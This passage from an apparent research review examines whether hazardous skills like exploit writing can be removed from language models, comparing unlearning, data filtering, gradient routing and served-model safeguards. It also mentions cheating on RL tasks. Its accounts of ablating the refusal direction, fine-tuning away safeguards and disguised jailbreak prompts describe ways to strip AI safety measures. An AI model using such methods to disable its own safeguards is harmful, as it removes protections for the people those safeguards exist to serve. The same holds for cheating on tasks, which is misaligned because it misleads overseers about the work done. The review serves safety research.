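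CIR is designed to remove facts. Its test questions came from a set that excluded questions requiring skill, and the method assumes that anything common across the training texts is irrelevant. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this assumption fails for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations are often common. It should also fail for general skills. The representations a model uses to read code would appear throughout a collection of texts about exploits, so CIR would protect them. It might remove specialist facts that an attacker needs, but it would leave the model's ability to reason about programs largely intact.

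Another approach was to train the model to give the answer's token a lower score. This was extremely effective at stopping the model from producing a harmful answer. As with French, though, the model could still recognize what it no longer tended to produce, in this case the right answer in a list.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

The format of a test affects whether it measures a model's knowledge or its tendency to refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two chat models with 8 billion parameters the WMDP questions in both open-ended and four-option multiple-choice form. Llama-3.1-8B refused in about 10% of its open-ended responses and Qwen3-8B in about 1%. Both models almost never refused in the multiple-choice form, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of ten open-ended attempts. When given the options, Llama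 answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused.

Most of the difference comes from the instruction to reply with a single letter. The researchers tested this on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly when given options. Adding the instruction lowered the probability that Llama's reply would begin with a typical refusal word from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

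In Llama, the open-ended versions of refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions were below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Ablating the refusal direction made Llama less likely to refuse the open-ended versions but hardly affected which letter it chose in the multiple-choice versions. The evidence from Qwen was much weaker, partly because Qwen refused so few questions.

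Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. When they ablated ten attention heads that favour answer letters, the probability of a refusal word in Llama rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports the idea, but the increase is small compared with the effect of the instruction, and refusal did not return in Qwen.

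A low score on open-ended questions can therefore mean that a model doesn't know the answers or that it won't give them. Ronchetti's edit to Qwen3.5-4B, for example, might have looked like successful unlearning on such questions, but it mostly made the model less willing to comply. A high multiple-choice score is evidence that a model knows the answers, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would refuse in ordinary use.

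A low multiple-choice score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. Ordinary refusal is an unlikely cause, but RMU's scrambling lowers the score, and so does removing an attention head that handles the question format. Researchers need to test with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and to know what else their edit changed.

### Telling absence from disuse

The easiest test is to ask for the same knowledge in a different language or format, or to supply the start of the answer. If the model succeeds, the knowledge was still there. Another test is to look for a direction whose ablation restores the knowledge without retraining. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes a related test, trying to restore individual features that unlearning was meant to remove. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses steering to reverse the suppression and to check whether one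 direction works across languages.

Knowledge can be hard to find in a model's activations even when the model still has it. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, s + b), where s is 0.9 for text about the subject being unlearned and 0.1 for other text. With b = 0, the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1. If unlearning lowers b to −1, both outputs become 0, but s still differs between the two kinds of text, and restoring b to 0 brings the original outputs back. With a smoother function, both outputs might be tiny but the first would still be larger, so a test that only checked whether the outputs were large would miss the difference.

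*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates both effects in a small network. It recommends that researchers include inputs that don't contain the target, measure both a signal's size and whether it still distinguishes cases, and specify which parts of the network can change during recovery. The experiment doesn't show that language models behave the same way, but these checks are sensible for them too.

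Retraining on independent facts is a stronger test than prompting, because it can undo a general tendency to withhold answers without teaching the answers under test. It can still miss knowledge that remains in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, retraining on some might not recover the others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still describes true forgetting, which would hold even against someone with the weights, as an open challenge.

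The test also doesn't work for skills. Facts about history can be independent of each other, but practice on some programming problems will make a model better at others, whether or not it could program before. Deeb and Roger give coding as their example of a capability they can't evaluate this way.

The best available way to test whether a skill was removed is to compare the unlearned model with a similar model that never learned the skill. If the unlearned model regains the skill with much less training than the other model needs to acquire it, the skill was probably still there. If both need about the same amount, the skill was more plausibly removed. Donoway and colleagues measure in bits how much useful structure training adds, which could make the comparison more precise. But someone has to train the second model, for example on data without the relevant material, and exploit writing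 overlaps so much with ordinary programming that it isn't obvious what that data should leave out.

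## Training a capability into parts that can be removed

Skills may be spread through a network simply because ordinary training gives a model no reason to keep them together. Suppose two weights, c and m, both contribute to a prediction about viruses, and the prediction is right when they add up to 10. The loss is

L = (c + m − 10)²

The gradient is 2(c + m − 10) for both weights, so if they start at 0, they rise together and stop at 5 each. The loss would be just as low with c at 10 and m at 0, or the reverse. A developer who later deletes m removes only half the knowledge, and by then other predictions may depend on c.

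If real models are like this, developers could make a capability removable by controlling which weights learn from which text. If the capability uses the same computations as everything else, no arrangement of the weights will separate it cleanly. Researchers have tested this approach mostly on knowledge of a subject, comparing the results with a model trained without any text about that subject.

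### Leaving the text out

Data filtering removes text about a subject before pretraining. This produces the clearest available example of a model without knowledge of that subject, though it doesn't localize anything.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a long list, removing about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final training phase. A weaker filter used a classifier to keep roughly half of the flagged documents in that final phase. Neither filter noticeably harmed unrelated abilities.

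The usual WMDP biology questions are a poor test of whether a model lacks biology knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, models scored each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

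The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the unlearning method that redirects activations on harmful text, but it did not teach the filtered models anything about the missing subject.

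O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens a lot, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. Filtered models can also use information they never learned, and they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

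Filtering training data seems to work much less well on dispositions. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas producing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. If they are right, developers can use filtering to prevent knowledge more easily than dispositions, even though knowledge is hard to remove after training and refusal is easy to switch off.

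Removing whole documents is rather crude, because a model can learn from fragments in the documents that remain. GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder and not training the model to predict them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation, since the models in the study spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute.

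Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. An AI judge rated their written answers to everyday health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Yet training the filtered models to refuse medical questions worked better than training the unfiltered model to do so, which suggests that a model can recognize questions about a subject without knowing much about it.

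### Routing the gradients

A filtered model has one fixed gap in its knowledge, so a developer who wants to offer virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. Filtering also leaves in any data the labels miss.

Gradient routing addresses both problems by training on all the text but controlling where the model learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. A developer labels some of the unwanted text and sets aside part of the network for it. The whole network helps to predict labelled text, but only the designated part learns from it. With learning rate η and gradients g, each training step is

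θ_part ← θ_part − η g_part

θ_rest ← θ_rest − η k g_rest,

where k is 0 for labelled text and 1 for other text. When training ends, the developer deletes the designated part. In the example with two weights, let m be the designated part. On labelled virology text, c stays at 0 and m rises to 10, so deleting m removes all of the knowledge.

Now suppose the labels cover only half of the virology text. Filtering discards the labelled half and trains c on the other half, so c still reaches 10. With routing, m learns from all of the text and c from only half of it. If labelled and unlabelled examples alternate in small steps, m rises twice as fast as c, and m stops at about 6.7 and c at about 3.3. If the labelled examples come first, c learns nothing, because m already makes the prediction correct, with no error left to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

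The researchers observed something similar in a language model with 303 million parameters. When the model was learning to predict the word "California", they let the gradient pass through only one of the numbers in the residual stream, across 13 layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted the gradient for those words. Increasing the number made the model write about California. Training can therefore determine which direction a concept occupies, as well as which weights produce it.

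The results were less clean for virology, where the method separated hazardous biology from ordinary text only after some retraining. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the whole model. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on web text, followed by two of the biology documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text.

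### Selective GradienT Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version of the procedure, called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). The original method blocked gradients partway through the network, which distorted the updates to other weights and still let some of the unwanted text change weights outside the designated part. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then discards the ones for weights that shouldn't learn from the labelled text. It also switches off the designated part while the model trains on text confidently labelled as harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. When text has no confident label, the model updates all its weights.

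In the main experiment, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The part designated for biology consisted of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article only one label, so articles labeled as medicine or chemistry must still have contained plenty of biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

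Among models that performed equally well on other subjects, those trained with SGTM were worse at biology than those trained with either filter. SGTM also slowed the learning of general knowledge, which was equivalent to losing 5–6% of the training compute. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
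|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million. The SGTM model therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject as the ordinary model had seen, which looks a lot like learning it again. The model unlearned with RMU needed about a tenth. But some of SGTM's resistance may come from its being a slightly worse model overall. When the researchers compared it with a less-trained version of the weakly filtered model that had equal general performance, the two relearned biology at much the same rate in the later stages.

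To test the effect of missing labels more precisely, they trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas all of it would have with filtering.

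Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Gradients were also consistent with absorption, since Spanish text mostly updated the Spanish part of the network when all masking was turned off. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two share so few words, and English performance still suffered. In a run with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model was only about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

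### One module per subject

GRAM, which stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Roland and colleagues add a small extra MLP for each subject to every layer, beside a large core MLP that is always on. If h is the input to this step, the output is

E_core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h),

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. For text about virology, the model uses the core and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from that text, and the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns, sometimes with a random module switched on so that it gets used to working with modules present.

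To compare subjects and model sizes, the researchers measure performance by a compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss L(s) after s steps. For a model with loss ℓ on some subject,

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ_baseline),

where ℓ_baseline is the baseline's final loss and L⁻¹ converts a loss back into a number of steps. The conversion matters because loss falls more and more slowly during training, so a small gap in loss can represent a lot of compute.

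The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. With a topic's module off, GRAM predicted stories on that topic as well as the baseline had after 77% of its training, on average (a compute ratio of 0.77).

| Method | Core topics | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
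| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Each adapter is a small addition to a model that has seen only the core topics, and is trained afterwards on one extra topic. MaxEnt is a post-hoc unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. A ratio of 0.77 is consistent with removal because a story about aliens is mostly an ordinary story, and even a model that had never seen one scored 0.78. GRAM closely matches filtering in every column. MaxEnt's removal was weaker to begin with and almost vanished after retraining on 128 short passages per topic.

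The same stories provide some of the best evidence on why knowledge spreads. Roland and colleagues varied the probability that the core would learn from text belonging to a module. When the core always learned from this text, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.89, rising to 0.97 after retraining. Giving a topic its own module seems to achieve very little if the rest of the network can learn the topic too. When the core never learned from this text, the ratio dropped to 0.69 before retraining and 0.78 after, but performance also fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on core topics and from 1.04 to 0.88 on the retained topic. Knowledge therefore spreads partly because nothing prevents it and partly because sharing it improves the model's performance.

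### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters. Its core data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had a module and about 40 million tokens. Lisp stood in for specialized programming, such as work on a company's private code. The core learned from the modules' text half of the time.

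GRAM again came close to data filtering on core, retained and removed subjects. With its module on, the model had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. GRAM also resisted recovery by fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning restored most of what MaxEnt had removed. The adapters performed about as well as GRAM. GRAM produced five versions of the model from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs.

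The four modules also worked together, allowing 16 combinations, although training never switched on more than one at a time. Virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. Combining adapters, by contrast, lowered performance in every subject. The modules can evidently hold knowledge of these subjects without interfering much with each other.

GRAM had a larger advantage when labels were missing. When half the labels were removed from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, as one would expect from absorption. GRAM's core performance was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, but real labelling errors are likely to cluster in the ambiguous documents.

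When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on its subject rose smoothly with that number while core performance stayed flat. One direction gives similar control over refusal, but here the number scales the output of 49 million parameters. Each module has 640 neurons per layer, so it can write in up to 640 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions. GRAM therefore localizes a subject in particular components, but not necessarily in a few directions in the activations.

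The adapters show roughly how large a change is needed to give a model knowledge of a subject. Each one changed the MLP matrices by a matrix of rank about 128, whereas the edit Abu Shairah and colleagues used to strengthen refusal had rank one. The comparison is loose, because Roland and colleagues chose the adapters' rank to match the size of GRAM's modules, and a lower rank might have been enough.

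### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion, and tested a version that kept only core knowledge and virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. Core performance stayed close to the baseline's, and the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Separation might get harder with size if larger models shared more between subjects, but Roland and colleagues suggest that more of what larger models learn about a subject is specific to it, while small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject.

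This trend is encouraging, but the ratio is measured against a baseline that also improves. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to lack. The 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter results each come from a single run, and a change in the training procedure at 5 billion made GRAM's retained performance look better than the trend.

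The larger models also resisted retraining better, but the test became easier to withstand as model size increased. The researchers always retrained on about half a million tokens per subject, which was roughly a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training set but only about 0.2% of that in the largest model's. An attacker with a fixed amount of text would face the same disadvantage against a larger model, but one who could collect more text for a more valuable model might not.

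Routing can also confine a disposition. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it during reinforcement learning to concentrate a tendency to cheat on tasks in an extra set of neurons. Deleting those neurons nearly eliminated the cheating in a model with 8 billion parameters. How easily something can be separated therefore depends at least partly on how the model was trained, not only on whether it is a disposition or a capability.

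### Would this work for writing exploits?

None of these experiments tested whether a model could write an exploit or any other practical program. The SGTM and GRAM evaluations measured how well models predicted text. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and scored possible answers. Rathi and Radford came closest to testing practical use by having models write answers to health questions, but those answers depend much more on knowing facts than on carrying out a long procedure.

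GRAM's "cybersecurity" data consisted of research papers on security, networking and operating systems. Deleting the cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting such papers, which is a much weaker result than making it unable to attack a computer. In one of the researchers' example sentences, the affected words included "attack" and "misclassify", but the attack was on a machine-learning classifier. The core also learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, 60 times as much text as the cybersecurity module had.

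The Lisp result involves something closer to a programming skill, but Lisp is unusually easy to label because its distinctive notation makes it clear whether a file is written in it. Exploits use the same languages as other programs, so the labels would have to reflect what the code is for. Much of the relevant text, such as a report explaining why a bug is dangerous and how to fix it, is also useful to defenders.

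Even perfect labels might not be enough to make the ability to write exploits removable. Routing could probably confine specialist facts, such as how a particular kind of flaw behaves, but the skills shared with ordinary programming would stay in the core. A capable programmer can often work out the missing facts or look them up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a passage that supplied what they didn't know, and a model with strong general programming skills might need only the documentation to fill in the missing facts.

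Cloud and colleagues raise the same problem for biology, where general sources may teach a model enough to infer what a filter left out. They argue that routing could still achieve a better trade-off than filtering by isolating a narrower set of abilities. They accept, however, that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* likewise warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models.

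Reinforcement learning on programming problems during post-training could also rebuild in the core the capability that pretraining had kept in a module. Roland and colleagues don't know how GRAM interacts with any later training.

A direct test would route security code and vulnerability reports to a module, put the model through normal post-training and then delete the module. Researchers could give the remaining model exploit tasks in a closed environment and ordinary debugging tasks, with and without documentation, and compare it with a filtered model that had the same post-training. If neither model could write exploits but both could still debug, exploit writing would be more separable than the skills it draws on suggest. If both could still write exploits with documentation, the module would have held little more than the facts.

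## Choosing between changing a disposition and removing a capability

A developer who doesn't want people to write exploits with a model can train it to refuse, or can try to make sure it lacks the skill. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the evidence on refusal suggests a simple argument:

1. Refusal and other dispositions are compact, meaning that a few directions in the activations control them.
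2. Skills such as exploit writing aren't compact.
3. Whatever is compact is cheap to change, for the developer and for anyone else who has the weights.
4. So refusal alone can't secure a hazardous skill in an open-weight model.

The conclusion is sounder than the argument for it, and would survive even if some of the premises turned out to be false.

### What the conclusion depends on

The premise that refusal is compact has known exceptions. Ablating one direction worked poorly on GPT-OSS-20B in one study, and Llama-2 mostly kept refusing after ablation when its system prompt told it to. But even if refusal took 50 directions, or nobody could find any that worked, anyone with the weights could still retrain the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews attempts to make safeguards resist retraining. Their developers often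 report resistance to thousands of training examples, but when other teams attacked these defences, the best withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards.

The conclusion therefore requires only an easy way to remove refusal without removing the skill. Ablation is convenient, but retraining would be enough.

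The premise that skills aren't compact affects whether a developer can remove a skill instead of relying on refusal. If exploit writing turned out to depend on three directions, the developer could delete them before release, which would be better than relying on refusal, since refusal would be no harder to remove than before. The developer would still have to check that the skill didn't return after retraining.

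Compact features aren't always easy to change. Nadaf edited a few persona dimensions out of a model's weights, and steering the model into misbehaviour was exactly as easy afterwards. A change can also be easy without being compact, since fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model. For refusal, compactness and ease of change go together fairly well, but this may not carry over to other dispositions.

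How difficult it is to remove safeguards also depends on who is trying. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have published, from skilled developers, professional teams and organizations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Most people lack the computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models, but a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The relevant measure is therefore how difficult removal is for the most capable group willing to share its work.

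Even so, the developer should remove the skill only if removal is possible and its benefits outweigh the loss of legitimate uses. For exploit writing, both conditions are open to doubt.

### Two aims with different opponents

Developers who try to prevent the use of a hazardous skill have to contend with people who want it and may work hard to get it. They usually face no such opposition when removing an unwanted disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users, because hardly anyone would bother to restore it.

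In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found the new version excessively sycophantic and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. It could do so because GPT-4o ran on its own servers, whereas nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. If the faulty disposition were compact, a developer might be able to correct it without discarding the rest of the update. Compactness makes refusal a weak safeguard against the use of a hazardous skill, but it also makes sycophancy or malice easier to fix, at least where a few directions control them.

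The correction has to last even when no one is trying to undo it. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode safety training, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could undo the developer's correction by accident.

Because refusal is so compact, developers can also strengthen it with a small edit. The rank-one edit by Abu Shairah and colleagues, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to what each layer writes, needed only 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and no training. The edited models refused more plainly harmful requests. They also resisted more harmful requests that had been disguised to get past refusals, with the share of successful attacks falling from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 42.3% to 8.2% in Gemma 2B. However, scores on a reading comprehension test of yes-or-no questions about short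 passages fell by 4.4 points in the smallest Qwen model and by 2.2 in the largest.

These attacks all work through the prompt. Against someone who can ablate the refusal direction, the edit adds nothing. Suppose it adds some amount c of r̂ to an activation x. Since r̂ has length 1, ablation gives

(x + cr̂) − r̂r̂ᵀ(x + cr̂) = x − r̂r̂ᵀx,

which is the result without the edit. However large c is, ablation removes it along with the rest of the component. Strengthening refusal in this way protects a model whose users can only send it text, and offers much less protection to one whose weights are public.

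### Fable and Mythos

When a company runs a model on its own servers, users can't ablate a direction or retrain the weights unless the company lets them. The company can also screen requests, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and change its safeguards after release. It can therefore keep a hazardous skill in the model and control who uses it.

In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed the Fable line because its most capable models could help people carry out cyberattacks or create dangerous weapons.

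When Fable and Mythos score differently on a test, the gap reflects tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores for the cybersecurity tests, including 89.6% on rediscovering known vulnerabilities. Since the underlying model is the same, Fable has that skill too, but the safeguards restrict its use.

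According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users could have Fable 5.1, the previous version, look for vulnerabilities in software but not develop exploits for them. The system redirected exploit writing, penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and some other security tasks to Anthropic's less capable Opus models. At least part of this safeguard therefore operates outside Fable's weights and would not stop someone who stole them.

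Restricting the use of a skill has fewer drawbacks than removing it, but it still lowers performance on ordinary programming. On a general test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards evidently couldn't cleanly separate hazardous security work from other programming. The same overlap makes exploit writing hard to remove from a model, but Anthropic can adjust what its safeguards block. It says that its newer cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests by mistake than the earlier ones did, partly because it decided to allow vulnerability searches. A developer that had removed the skill couldn't have reversed its decision so easily, and couldn't have offered the skill to vetted defenders.

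How much this supports restricting use depends on how well the safeguards hold. Anthropic reports that neither its own tests nor outside organizations' tests found a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. That is encouraging, but determined attackers have more time than testers and could still find one.

Served models also become more like released ones when companies let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both the open Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. The paper argues that restricting downloads therefore leaves the underlying weakness in place. This is true of any service that allows unrestricted fine-tuning. But a company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and withdraw it, all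 of which is impossible once someone has a copy of the weights.

### What open-weight developers have chosen

Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, set out its position in a framework it developed with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization (Tse et al.). Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. They are sceptical about safeguards added later. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods, and they note that developers have demonstrated removable modules only at small scale.

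Fine-tuning can still teach a model a capability it never had. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI also found a version of filtering ineffective on its gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works for whole fields of science but fails for narrower topics, as it seems to for dispositions. They leave open whether it could separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

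In the framework's example from Z.AI's own practice, the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered it more widely through its own service. This gives defenders a head start and gives the developer a chance to stop before the weights are public. Once they are, everyone has the same model, and the delay hasn't made its refusal any harder to remove. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models, so relying on refusal becomes riskier as models grow.

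When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the model, rather than how often it refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version on biological tasks with web browser access and another on security puzzles in a programming environment, aiming for the highest possible performance. Both versions performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for "High" capability in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

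This reasoning judges the model by what it can do once refusal is removed. The developer didn't have to choose between changing a disposition and removing a capability, because the capability was low enough to release. If the model had been above the threshold, the developer would have had to remove the skill or keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it, and suspending the release if that crosses a red line.

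### The costs of removing a skill

Removing a hazardous skill takes it away from everyone, including people who would use it for defence. Tse and colleagues list vulnerability research and incident response among the benefits of open weights, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own computers without depending on a few companies. A hospital that can't send its network data to an outside service might need such a model. An attacker could switch to another model that still has the skill.

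Removing a model's ability to write exploits could also damage its ability to reason about what a program is doing, which it needs for work outside security. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare crash that engineers at the investment firm Millennium had failed to explain for several years. A developer that removed too much could lose this kind of debugging as well.

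Removing knowledge can also change a model's dispositions. *Beyond Forgetting* reports several cases where this happened when unlearning used a concept's direction instead of RMU's random vector. When the researchers unlearned hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B by ablating a truthfulness direction on hazardous text, the model's average score on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA fell by 14 points. In another test, they pushed the activations towards positive sentiment, and the share of negative film reviews that the model correctly labelled as negative fell from 82.5% to 43.9%. With a random vector, it fell only to 77.1%. The researchers chose the concept vectors to produce such side effects, so a careful developer could probably avoid the worst of them, but would still have to test for changes unrelated to the removed knowledge.

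### When an edit to refusal spreads

Changing a disposition takes little work, but limiting the change to one subject can be hard. A company that makes tools for security professionals might want a model to stop refusing cybersecurity questions without changing what it refuses on other subjects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one from the Mistral family and one from Qwen. They trained the models to refuse less often on one subject, then measured refusals on seven.

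The table shows the MMLU score and the percentage of prompts refused on four of the subjects. Each cell gives the figure for Mistral first, then Qwen. "Safety" refers to prompts drawn from general collections of harmful requests.

| Test | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, others rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0, 93.0 | 6.0, 10.0 | 10.0, 13.0 | 69.5, 55.0 |
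| Safety | 94.0, 98.0 | 64.0, 91.0 | 36.6, 18.3 | 40.9, 16.1 |
| Bias | 96.5, 100.0 | 94.5, 94.5 | 39.5, 62.0 | 56.5, 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.0, 100.0 | 96.5, 71.0 | 94.0, 83.0 |
| MMLU | 59.1, 71.7 | 59.4, 71.5 | 58.0, 71.5 | 58.2, 70.2 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had fairly narrow effects in Qwen, but in Mistral it also lowered safety refusals by 30 points. Unlearning safety refusals had much wider effects. In Mistral, safety refusals, cybersecurity refusals and refusals on the bias test each fell by 57 points, though the training targeted only safety refusals.

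To limit the loss of refusals on other subjects, Mushtaq and colleagues also trained the models on examples of those refusals while unlearning safety refusals (last column). The added training fully restored cybersecurity refusals in Mistral but not in Qwen, and refusals on the bias test remained far below their original level in both models.

The researchers call the spread "emergent misalignment", but they measured only a fall in refusals, which is a milder problem than malicious answers. The stable MMLU scores also partly reflect how the researchers chose which version of each model to test, since they picked versions whose scores on five MMLU subjects had dropped by less than 3%. They tested only two small models, so their results can't establish how common the effect is.

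Even so, the pattern makes sense if refusals on different subjects share a mechanism. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for safety overlapped with the activations for all the other subjects, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with the activations for safety. The effects of the edits spread across subjects in roughly the same way. Refusal is easy to change as a whole because it is compact, but this overlap may make it hard to change refusals on just one subject. A developer who wants a narrow change should therefore measure refusals on many other subjects, since a benchmark of general knowledge wouldn't detect unintended changes in refusal.

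### Doing both, or spreading refusal out

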